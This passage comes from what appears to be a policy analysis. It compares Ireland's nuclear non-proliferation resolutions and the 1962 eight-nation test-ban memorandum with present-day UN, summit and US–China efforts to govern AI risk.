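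The Irish did not give way immediately. In mid-November Ronan told an American delegate that "control" had become "possession" in the second promise. The delegate replied that this would cause difficulties, according to his report to the US State Department (1961). The final text, in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions adopted on reports of the First Committee* (1961), went back to "control". Nuclear states would promise not to relinquish control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them, and other states would promise not to manufacture weapons or "otherwise acquire control" of them. An American warhead kept under American guard in a Belgian depot would therefore break neither promise.

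Ireland also made a concession to the Soviet Union by moving the reference to inspection from the operative part of the resolution to the preamble. The Soviet bloc's spokesman supported the text, while still complaining that it ignored weapons stationed abroad. That left France, which would have abstained. The Irish suggested that adoption by acclamation might make France's position easier, and the French agreed "with some reluctance". A Peruvian delegate proposed acclamation from the floor, and the Assembly adopted resolution 1665 on 4 December.

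A Swedish resolution adopted the same day shows how much the wording mattered. Sweden and seven other states asked the Secretary-General to find out on what terms non-nuclear countries would promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and not to host another country's. The last point directly concerned NATO's stockpiles. The United States, Britain and most of their European allies voted against the resolution, which passed in committee by 57 to 12 with 32 abstentions. Ireland voted for it but had declined to co-sponsor, because it did not think it could ask countries to refuse an ally's nuclear weapons.

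The Irish formula avoided the dispute over nuclear sharing but did not settle it. In the early 1960s the United States promoted a Multilateral Force, a fleet armed with nuclear weapons that NATO members would crew and run together. Hautecouverture considers the resulting American–Soviet quarrel the main reason treaty negotiations did not get going between 1961 and 1965.

### How much of the treaty was Ireland's doing?

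O'Driscoll (2023), in *Ireland*, calls Aiken the "central architect" of the first multilateral initiative against the spread of nuclear weapons. The best evidence is in the wording, since the exchange Aiken proposed in 1958 reappeared in each later resolution and then in the NPT. The NPT's final bargain also gave the non-nuclear states some things Aiken had not asked for. The Irish resolution of 1960 may also have influenced the American disarmament plan of September 1961. When British officials raised Ireland's new draft with Washington, they remarked that the plan's language was very close to that of the 1960 resolution.

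But the borrowing went in both directions. Ireland had revised its 1959 text several times to win American support, and American law already barred the government from transferring custody of nuclear weapons. The Irish and the Americans converged on the word "control". Others had also noticed the problem. India's delegate reminded the committee in 1961, rather condescendingly in Ronan's view, that Krishna Menon had raised it in 1956. If Ireland had stayed silent, Sweden or India would probably have made a proposal, though the fate of the Swedish text suggests that NATO might have found it unacceptable.

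The two powers also had their own reasons to agree, as Aiken recognised. In August 1959 he told an American diplomat that Moscow would welcome a ban because it would give the Soviets an excuse to refuse nuclear weapons to China, East Germany and Poland (US State Department, *Irish Draft Resolution on Nuclear Club Revision No 2*, 1959). Moscow had cancelled its nuclear agreement with China two months earlier. By late September 1961 both powers had mentioned the spread of nuclear weapons in their disarmament papers as something that states might deal with early. In a speech that autumn, Aiken suggested that only experts from the nuclear powers should draft the treaty. Ireland later stayed out of the detailed talks in Geneva on the ground that the nuclear powers and the ENDC had the necessary knowledge.

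The change of president was probably the largest single cause of the American shift in 1961. The 1961 text demanded more than the one on which Washington had abstained a year earlier, so Ireland had not won the American vote by asking for less. According to the Wilson Center's account, Aiken waited impatiently for Eisenhower to leave office. When an administration arrived that wanted a text, Ireland had one ready, with three years of votes behind it and no government on record against it. That plausibly brought forward the agreement on principle and helped to fix its terms. It is much harder to argue that there would have been no NPT without Ireland, because seven more years of work followed, most of it by other people. The General Assembly needed a further resolution in 1965 to set out the treaty's principles. Irish ministers now tend to praise Aiken for the balance of obligations, but Hautecouverture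 credits it to the 1965 resolution.

There is also some doubt about whether this was the achievement of a neutral state. Ireland belonged to no alliance and had stayed out of the Second World War. But Christophe Gillissen, in a study of Irish votes at the UN quoted by Hautecouverture, concluded that Ireland was not one of the neutral and non-aligned states but "a small progressive Western state". Aiken would not have objected much to that description. When American diplomats complained that the 1959 draft put the United States on the same level as the Soviet Union, he replied with some annoyance that Ireland had denounced Soviet conduct in Hungary and Tibet.

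Ireland's position outside NATO helped mainly because it left Aiken free to act. Norway and Canada, both NATO members, sympathised with the proposal in 1958 but still abstained. Ireland could table a text that its friends disliked and keep tabling it. It probably also helped that Ireland was recognisably Western, since Washington kept negotiating the wording with a government it considered friendly. The Soviet bloc could judge the draft by reading it, so it did not need to think Ireland impartial.

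### The United Nations and AI

Five recent AI initiatives could each be considered the counterpart of the Irish resolutions. Only one, the Paris Call, contains promises that the signatories make to one another, and neither the United States nor China has signed it.

In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's main allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

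The comparison with Ireland's votes gives little reason to expect American consent. Eisenhower's government disliked Aiken's proposal and worked against it in private, but never voted against it. The allies' behaviour is more promising. Many NATO members abstained with Washington in 1960, but they did not follow it at all in 2026. An American ally today may be freer to submit a proposal on AI than Norway was to support one on nuclear weapons.

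The panel assesses evidence, so it resembles the study commission in Aiken's withdrawn draft. The panel's preliminary report, summarised in Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), found no robust way to evaluate AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. It also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and operating inside companies. Findings like these can give governments a common description of the danger, which was all that Aiken obtained in 1958, but they do not establish what any government should give up.

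Governments, companies and researchers discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested aiming for a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning shared terms, comparable classifications of risk and compatible systems for reporting incidents. Any later agreement to exchange warnings would need compatible incident reports, but a state could adopt all of these measures without restraining any AI developer. Chatham House says the approach cannot bind the United States or China and expects it to work best among other countries.

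### Red lines, a deadline and the Paris Call

More than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures went further in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which they launched during the General Assembly's opening week in September 2025. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. Their examples included giving AI command of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human control. Less than a month before the deadline, governments had reached no such agreement.

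These prohibitions would apply to everyone equally, which avoids Aiken's problem of "haves" and "have nots". But the call does not specify what promises the United States and China would exchange, or what countries without frontier AI would contribute. Its signatories were also private individuals and organisations, who can put pressure on governments but cannot propose a resolution, or amend it and try again the next year.

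On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a new deadline of one year for countries to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (November 2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His proposal adds a date and an institution but doesn't specify what the overseers would check, so it is closer to a statement of concern than to an exchange. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do nearly all the persuading.

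The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security contains reciprocal promises. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. A company that shares an alert can expect to receive other companies' alerts, so the exchange is real but limited. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when testing applies.

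The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, but other leading American companies did. Ireland's nuclear resolutions offer no real parallel, because governments owned all the weapons. The companies' signatures give the Paris Call some practical reach inside the United States, but they cannot reassure China about what the US government will do. France convened the Paris Call, though in 1961 it came closest of any state to spoiling the unanimity behind Ireland's resolution.

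### What Washington and Beijing will accept from the UN

American policy has moved in the opposite direction from the one that helped Aiken. In March 2024 the Biden administration sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored and which passed without a vote. China's own resolution, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, also passed without a vote that July, with the United States as a co-sponsor. Neither resolution imposed any limits. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Five months later the United States voted against the panel. It objects to the UN having such a role, so better drafting alone is unlikely to change its position.

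China says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and its vote for the panel fits that position. It has also set up its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its proposals focus on access, development and respect for national sovereignty, and much less on limits to what Chinese developers may build. The Soviet bloc's votes are a reason not to read too much into this support. Moscow voted for the Irish paragraph in 1958, when doing so required nothing of it and isolated the Americans, but abstained a year later when it disliked the terms. The extent of China's support for UN rules will be unclear until someone proposes a rule that would restrict China.

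In a draft modelled on Aiken's, states whose companies build frontier AI could promise not to release or hand over the weights of models above some level of danger, and other states could promise not to build or acquire such models. The obvious obstacle is open-weight release. Chatham House describes many countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, so the first promise would restrict China more, much as a ban on "giving" nuclear weapons would have restricted NATO.

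The 1961 solution would not work for AI models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of it, whereas the United States could keep control of a warhead it put in Belgium. The drafters would have to exempt most models and ban the release only of those that failed a test, for instance of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they would have to agree on that test. The second promise would also have to come with some compensation, because countries that already worry about depending on American and Chinese technology would be agreeing to keep depending on it.

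Any UN member, neutral or not, could table such a text. Chatham House recommends Britain for the related job of rallying middle powers behind common technical standards, because Britain has expertise in AI safety and talks to both Washington and Beijing. A first draft would very likely fail, as Aiken's did. Its sponsor could still ask for a vote on a single paragraph recognising the danger, see who abstained, and spend the following year finding out which words the abstainers could not accept.

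## Hosting talks and bringing scientists together

A government that offers to host talks asks less of the United States and China than one that proposes a resolution, because the two countries can attend talks without accepting any rule. The host's influence depends on whether it only provides the venue or also calls the meeting.

### What a host controls

Any host chooses the site, provides security and decides who gets a visa. A host that convenes the meeting also draws up the invitation list, proposes the agenda and usually supplies the staff who circulate drafts and keep the record (the secretariat). It can keep reporters out of the room, but delegates may still talk to them afterwards. It does not control whether invitees come, what instructions they bring or whether they sign anything.

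Switzerland only hosted the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC), which met in the UN's building in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union had settled the committee's membership and procedure. The British government, by contrast, controlled nearly everything about the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023.

Visas may matter more than they seem to, because a host country can use them to keep people out of talks. In 1988 the United States refused one to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who was due to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva and Arafat spoke there, though the move did not make anyone agree.

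### Geneva and Vienna

The ENDC's successor, the Conference on Disarmament, still meets at the Palais des Nations in Geneva. Its members finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention there in 1992 and then negotiated most of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. They have not produced a treaty since, although the venue and the consensus rule have not changed. Vienna has hosted the International Atomic Energy Agency since 1957 and also hosts the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests.

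Two sets of talks in Vienna also suggest that Soviet policy mattered more than the venue. NATO and Warsaw Pact countries negotiated there over troop cuts in central Europe from 1973 to early 1989 without reaching an agreement. In March 1989, after Soviet policy had changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, they opened new talks on conventional forces in the same city, and by November 1990 they had a treaty.

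The two superpowers held their first talks on limiting strategic weapons in neutral cities, alternating between Helsinki and Vienna from 1969 to 1972. But they and Britain concluded the 1963 test ban in Moscow, in under two weeks, after years of talks in neutral Geneva. A city that both sides accept may help talks start sooner, but it is hard to find an arms control agreement that would have failed elsewhere.

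### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed a declaration at Bletchley on 1 November 2023. They recognised that frontier AI posed serious risks and that governments needed to work together on them, but they accepted no limits on the technology.

On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments and developers should cooperate on testing models. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries and the EU, along with American, British and French companies. Singapore was the only one of the ten countries not allied with the United States. Neither China nor any Chinese company was on the list. Britain had included China in the statement of principle but not in the session on testing, where each rival would most want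 to know what the other was doing.

Bletchley had two lasting products, Britain's AI Safety Institute and a scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government statement to the UK Parliament records the launch of both. The report's latest edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

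In Seoul in May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. A larger group of ministers promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made the most specific promises of the series. They promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

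France widened the summit agenda in February 2025 to include jobs, energy use and AI for the public good. About sixty countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", while the British government complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security. France was able to put less emphasis on safety, but doing so did not win over Washington and lost the support of Britain, which had started the summit series.

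India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven themes, only one of which was safe and trusted AI. More than 80 countries signed the declaration at first, and the number of countries and organisations endorsing it later reached 91, according to a Chinese-language account, 天天值得买's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026). The endorsers included the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia. The declaration was the first since Bletchley to have both American and Chinese support, which India obtained with a broad text that placed no limits on frontier AI.

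India has since moved closer to the United States. In November it joined the US and other partners in a pact on critical minerals, chip design and energy for AI (Hindustan Times, *San Francisco Declaration*, 2026).

### Geneva in 2027

Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would host the next summit and called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" (Swissinfo, 2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from the Swiss communications office, gives the dates as 21 and 22 June and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government has two priorities, prosperity through AI and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". In July, a minister added a third concern, access to AI for everyone, including developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

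Safety is therefore still on the agenda, but it was once the whole subject and is now half of a theme. The hosts are probably responding to the governments they invite. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that governments consulted before the UN's Global Dialogue ranked help with building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. A host that wants ninety signatures will tend to put development near the top of the agenda.

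Switzerland still has some freedom to choose otherwise. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million and rules out sponsor influence on the agenda or the political results. The Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN for ten years, to shape the programme. CERN has long brought together scientists from rival countries, so Gianotti may be better placed than most diplomats to arrange a technical session that includes Chinese and American developers. Switzerland has not publicly committed to such a session so far.

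### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore tried a narrower approach two months after the Paris summit. On 26 April 2025, its government brought together more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped organise the meeting, told Euronews (2025) that the summit in Paris had left a "misimpression" that people disagreed about safety.

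According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue, Ong et al., 2025), an eight-member committee, including two members from Tsinghua University in Beijing, drafted the document from existing reports. The committee sent the draft to all the participants and revised it over several rounds, keeping the points that had broad support. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and all spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

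The committee sorted the research into three areas. Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, which includes finding ways for outsiders to test a model without being able to steal it. Development means specifying how a system should behave, building it to do so and checking the result. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when something goes wrong. The committee left out policy, which made agreement much easier.

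Its most useful idea for a broker is "areas of mutual interest", meaning findings that a developer would gain from sharing even with a competitor. The committee suggested risk thresholds and some verification methods as candidates, and compared this kind of sharing to Boeing and Airbus's cooperation on aviation safety. The comparison is slightly too optimistic, because regulators require airlines and manufacturers to report accidents, whereas no authority oversees both American and Chinese AI developers. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so developers have a commercial reason to keep some safety findings secret.

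IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, organised a second meeting on 17–19 May 2026 (IMDA, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, 2026). The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), had contributors from 13 countries. They made societal resilience, previously part of control, a fourth area because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people must be able to interrupt an agent.

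The change in contributors may matter more. No Chinese AI company appeared on the list in 2025, but the 2026 list included staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and two people from a research academy under China's industry ministry. Five of the fourteen steering committee members came from Chinese institutions, and the secretariat combined IMDA staff with people from Concordia AI in Beijing and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Huawei is under heavy American sanctions, so a meeting in California might have had trouble including it.

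Several governments or their safety institutes took part, including those of Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, but no US federal agency appears on either year's list. The contributors describe their text as scientific and "not a policy document", and it contains nothing for the US government to reject or carry out.

Singapore's government has since gone further. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports a speech that foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan gave to the General Assembly on 26 September. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a pause, but he wanted governments to explore a convention on AI safeguards and perhaps an agency for technical standards. A framework convention, like the one on climate change, sets out principles and institutions first and usually leaves specific limits for later.

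### Unofficial talks between scientists

"Track 2" talks are meetings between experts who do not represent their governments. The longest-running Track 2 talks on AI between China and the United States need no third party. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The participants have discussed military AI, loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and have published three reports on terminology. Without agreed terms, two governments could sign the same sentence in two languages and mean different things by it.

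The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, also bring Western and Chinese scientists together. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both based in China, convened the dialogues, and all four later sat on Singapore's 2026 steering committee. Singapore was therefore adding companies and official support to an existing network.

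There is little evidence that any of this reached governments. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a subject close to what the Tsinghua–Brookings group had been discussing. The timing is consistent with the group having influenced the agreement, but both governments had their own reasons to want that rule. Xiao and colleagues write that unofficial talks build expert agreement that can "eventually support official talks", but they give no example of an official who adopted something from such talks.

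The Cold War provides a better-documented case. In 1962, Pugwash, an unofficial conference of scientists, met in London, the capital of a NATO country rather than a neutral one. American and Soviet participants there suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations to detect nuclear tests, and Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the two leaders could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

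### Whether Washington and Beijing need a host

Most of the recent official contact on AI has taken place in the two powers' own countries:

| Date | Place | Who met | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials | First official talks |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Human control of nuclear use |
| October 2025 | Busan | Trump and Xi | General support for cooperation |
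| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| September 2026 | New York | Bessent and He | Agreement to continue; an alert system proposed |
| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | Endorsement of the New York results |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Further discussion of AI |

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase. *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (The Star, 2026) reported that officials then worked on AI as a possible outcome for Shenzhen. Geneva is the only neutral venue in the table. The talks there opened a channel but led to no second round under Biden. The one firm principle came from the leaders themselves in Lima, at a regional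 summit both were attending anyway.

The 2025 trade war between the United States and China is the best argument for holding talks in a third country. With tariffs at their height, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in Geneva, and later in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. For either side, going to the other's capital might have looked like giving in. Three of the five cities were in NATO countries, so the host only had to be outside the United States and China, a condition many governments could meet.

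Hosting is therefore a weak form of brokerage by the five conditions set out earlier. Both powers seem to prefer some agreement to none on incident alerts, though not on limits to development. A host can only remove obstacles such as a lack of contact or fear of losing face, and in 2026 neither of these has stopped the two leaders from meeting. Another venue could easily replace the host's. Trust in the host is the easiest condition to meet, because delegates have to trust its discretion but not its judgement. Direct talks have lately done at least as well as hosted ones.

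The United States is also gathering supporters through Pax Silica, and China through its new AI cooperation organisation, which has no Western members. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much on AI unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems.

Singapore's scientific meetings meet the conditions better, because they include companies and researchers whom official talks leave out, and the participants have their own technical knowledge. Their standing in Washington and Beijing depends on Singapore not being seen to choose a side, which is becoming harder. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that China has invited Singapore to join the AI cooperation organisation and that the government is considering the offer. In December an American official was "very impressed" by Singapore's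 cooperation with new export controls, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026). That praise may lead Beijing to doubt Singapore's neutrality.

Direct talks have one weakness that a permanent office could help with. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes the new alert channel as essentially an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff behind it. Such a line could lapse when either man leaves office or the trade truce breaks down. A small joint office in Geneva or Singapore would be less vulnerable to either event. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar body in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, to handle questions about compliance with their first agreements on strategic weapons. It met in Geneva and had only American and Soviet members.

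## Drafting a compromise: the 1962 test-ban memorandum and the US–China AI talks

In April 1962 the ENDC's eight non-aligned members wrote their own compromise. American, British and Soviet negotiators had spent more than three years in Geneva without agreeing how to check for secret nuclear tests. All three governments accepted the eight-nation memorandum as a basis for negotiation, but none changed its position on the main dispute that spring.

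### Why inspection blocked a test ban

Distant instruments could detect a nuclear explosion in the air or under water. An underground explosion was harder to identify, because its tremor resembled that of a small earthquake. Seismologists hoped to tell the two apart by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. But background noise hides that first movement if the signal is weak.

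Western and Soviet scientists had agreed on the outline of a detection system in 1958. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how American tests later that year suggested that the system would work less well than the scientists had thought. American physicists also calculated that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. Hans Bethe, who favoured a test ban, had to explain this to the Soviet scientists in 1959 and was "deeply embarrassed", because it implied that the Soviets might cheat on a massive scale.

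Western governments wanted the right to inspect the site of any tremor that instruments could not identify. Their first plan called for 160 to 170 detection stations around the world employing about 10,000 people, more than twice the staff of the UN Secretariat. No technician would work in his own country. Under the Soviet plan, each country would run its own stations with one or two foreign observers, and inspections would be rare and subject to a Soviet veto. Many of the American scientists at the 1959 talks concluded that the number of inspections was essentially a political question.

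In November 1961 the Soviet Union abandoned the idea of a joint system. It proposed a ban that each side would check by national technical means, meaning its own instruments for watching the other from outside. Underground tests would also stop, without inspection, until the powers agreed on controls as part of general disarmament. Soviet officials said that foreign inspectors would be spies. The American and British governments replied in April 1962 that in "a great many cases" instruments could not tell an earthquake from an explosion, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

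### What the eight proposed

The memorandum of 16 April was short, and its sponsors called its contents "suggestions and ideas". The text, printed in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 From the Co-Chairmen* (1962), had three main parts:

1. **National detection stations.** The system would use the observation posts that countries already ran, with better instruments, and new posts if the parties agreed that they were necessary.
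2. **An international commission.** A small number of highly qualified scientists, "possibly" from non-aligned countries, would process all the data and report any explosion or suspicious event.
3. **Visits to suspicious sites.** If the commission could not tell what had happened, it would consult the government concerned about further steps, including a visit. That government would give "speedy and full co-operation".

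The commission would then send its assessment to all the parties, and each would decide for itself what to do about the treaty. The plan spared the Soviet Union a network of foreign-run stations and gave the West an international body entitled to the facts.

The memorandum was ambiguous about whether a government had to invite the commission to visit. Every party would accept an obligation to give the commission the facts it needed, and "pursuant to this obligation" the parties "could invite" it to the site. "Obligation" suggests that a government had to issue the invitation, but "could" suggests that it was free not to.

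| | What the eight wrote | Soviet reading | American reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations | National networks, with new posts if necessary | National stations, each under its own government | One linked system with common procedures and new posts to fill gaps |
| Commission | A few scientists, possibly non-aligned | A body that studies whatever governments send it | A body with its own standards and staff, including members from the nuclear powers |
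| Visits | Parties "could invite" the commission | Only when the state chooses | Compulsory when the commission thinks a visit essential |

Much of the Soviet reading of the stations and the commission in the table comes from the American delegate, Arthur Dean, who had no reason to be generous to the Soviet side. The Soviet reading of visits comes from the Soviet delegates themselves.

### Accepting a text without moving

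The Soviet government said on 19 April that it was willing to study the proposals as a basis for further negotiations. The United States and Britain accepted them as "one of the bases". Six days after the Soviet reply, the United States began a new series of atmospheric tests in the Pacific.

On 3 May the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, told the test-ban subcommittee that inspectors could come if and when a state invited them. He argued that the promise of "full co-operation" did not change this, because it referred back to the sentence about invitations. Dean maintained that inspection was obligatory. He then listed what the eight had left open, including the commission's size, voting rules, standards and funding, and whether its scientists would represent governments (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting*, 1962). Valerian Zorin, also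 speaking for the Soviet Union, was blunter about invitations: "It is we who will do this". The British chairman read his words back at the subcommittee's next meeting.

Dean's questions were reasonable, but they also had a tactical purpose, which the American delegation explained to Washington on 16 May in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. The delegation reported that for four weeks it had directed nearly all its statements on a test ban to the memorandum, taking care not to give up any part of the American position or seem to accept anything inconsistent with it. A long list of points for discussion had helped to create the "impression that we too are seriously exploring its potentialities". The Soviet Union therefore could not claim to be the only power that took the memorandum seriously.

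The delegation saw another advantage in arguing over what the text meant. The eight had been deterred from explaining their own document because they could not do so without taking sides between East and West. The tactic would fail only if the Soviet Union became more flexible, and especially if it produced a draft treaty based on the memorandum. The United States would then need new instructions. Until then, the delegation advised, any new American proposal should be "at least superficially" related to the eight-nation plan.

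The telegram is direct evidence only of American motives. But the Soviet Union also gave up little by accepting the memorandum, because it interpreted the text as allowing it to refuse every inspection.

On 29 May Dean made a more substantial point, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Eighteenth Meeting* (1962). Under every earlier Western plan, the rival nuclear side could start an inspection. Under the memorandum, a commission of mostly non-aligned scientists would decide when to ask for one. This would prevent American officials from choosing a Soviet site out of curiosity, and the Soviet Union would have to answer to people with no stake in the dispute.

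The eight had found a useful job for outsiders, but neither power was quite ready to hand that decision to them. Soviet delegates said that even neutral inspectors might spy. Dean himself had argued on 3 May that the commission's scientists should represent their governments, including those of the nuclear powers.

### Attempts to repair the memorandum

By August the positions had moved a little. Sir Michael Wright, for Britain, told the committee that the West no longer wanted 380 foreigners to run 19 stations in the Soviet Union and would accept Soviet staff instead. The West had first wanted up to twenty inspections a year, then between twelve and twenty, and would now discuss fewer. Wright thought the remaining gap was between that number and zero. He welcomed a remark by the Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, that inspection by invitation did not rule out inspection in particular cases.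 But according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Seventy-Second Meeting* (1962), Wright also recalled Tsarapkin saying in 1959 that a state caught up in secret testing would "of course never" let an inspection team in.

Brazil's delegate had said that the eight would accept any interpretation the nuclear powers could agree on. This was tactful and suited sponsors who wanted above all to keep the talks going, but it also meant that nobody would say which reading was right.

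In November the memorandum's sponsors began to propose fixes, which the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1962) attached to its report to the General Assembly. India observed that one side insisted on compulsory inspections while the other said it would invite inspectors in some circumstances, so both expected some visits. It suggested that they agree on a small quota of invitations for the first year, to be issued if the commission asked, and revise the number as instruments improved.

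Under Mexico's proposal, a state could decline to invite the commission, but its refusal would automatically release the other side from an interim halt to underground tests. Mexico doubted that any government would want the blame for that. Sweden wanted to set up the commission at once, on an interim basis, so that scientists could start work while the diplomats negotiated. Brazil suggested banning the larger underground explosions first and lowering the threshold as detection improved.

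India's and Mexico's proposals were better drafted than the original memorandum. India replaced a dispute about principle with one about a number, and Mexico stated the consequences of refusing. If the eight had included something similar in April, the two powers would have found it harder to accept the text while interpreting it in opposite ways, but they might also have rejected it outright.

The General Assembly had meanwhile called for all tests to stop by 1 January 1963. If that proved impossible, it recommended a ban on tests above ground and under water, and an interim halt to underground tests, with an international scientific commission helping to verify the halt. The resolution passed by 75 votes to none, with 21 abstentions. But when the Assembly voted on each paragraph separately, the United States and Britain opposed the deadline and the Soviet bloc opposed the fallback, according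 to another U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*.

In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. The United States eventually lowered its demand to seven. The two governments were now bargaining over a quota, much as India had suggested, but they never agreed on a number.

### The treaty of 1963

The American, British and Soviet governments ended the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Their representatives initialled it in Moscow on 25 July 1963, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments to detect them. Underground tests remained legal as long as radioactive debris did not cross a border. The treaty did not provide for a commission, monitoring stations or inspection visits, so it no longer mattered whether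 a government could decline to invite inspectors.

The eight did not invent this solution. The United States and Britain had proposed a ban limited to atmospheric and underwater tests in April 1959, according to the IAEA, and in August 1962 they put forward a draft treaty much like the final one. The Soviet draft of November 1961 covered the same three environments as the final treaty but demanded an unverified halt to underground tests. Khrushchev made the decisive change in July 1963 by dropping that demand.

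Several non-aligned governments had disliked the idea of a partial ban. Burma's delegate, James Barrington, told the General Assembly in October 1962 that a partial ban was unlikely to last. Ceylon's delegate said the search for better weapons would continue underground. The ban lasted, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground for decades.

Barrington nevertheless told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that the memorandum had "certainly unfrozen the situation" (*First Committee, 1249th Meeting*, 1962). He said the two sides had shared no common ground in March, but by October the Soviet Union accepted an international commission that might sometimes visit its territory, and the West accepted national stations and fewer inspections. Three weeks earlier, however, Jain had written secretly for India's foreign ministry that both sides had welcomed the plan but made no progress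 because each had interpreted it in its own way.

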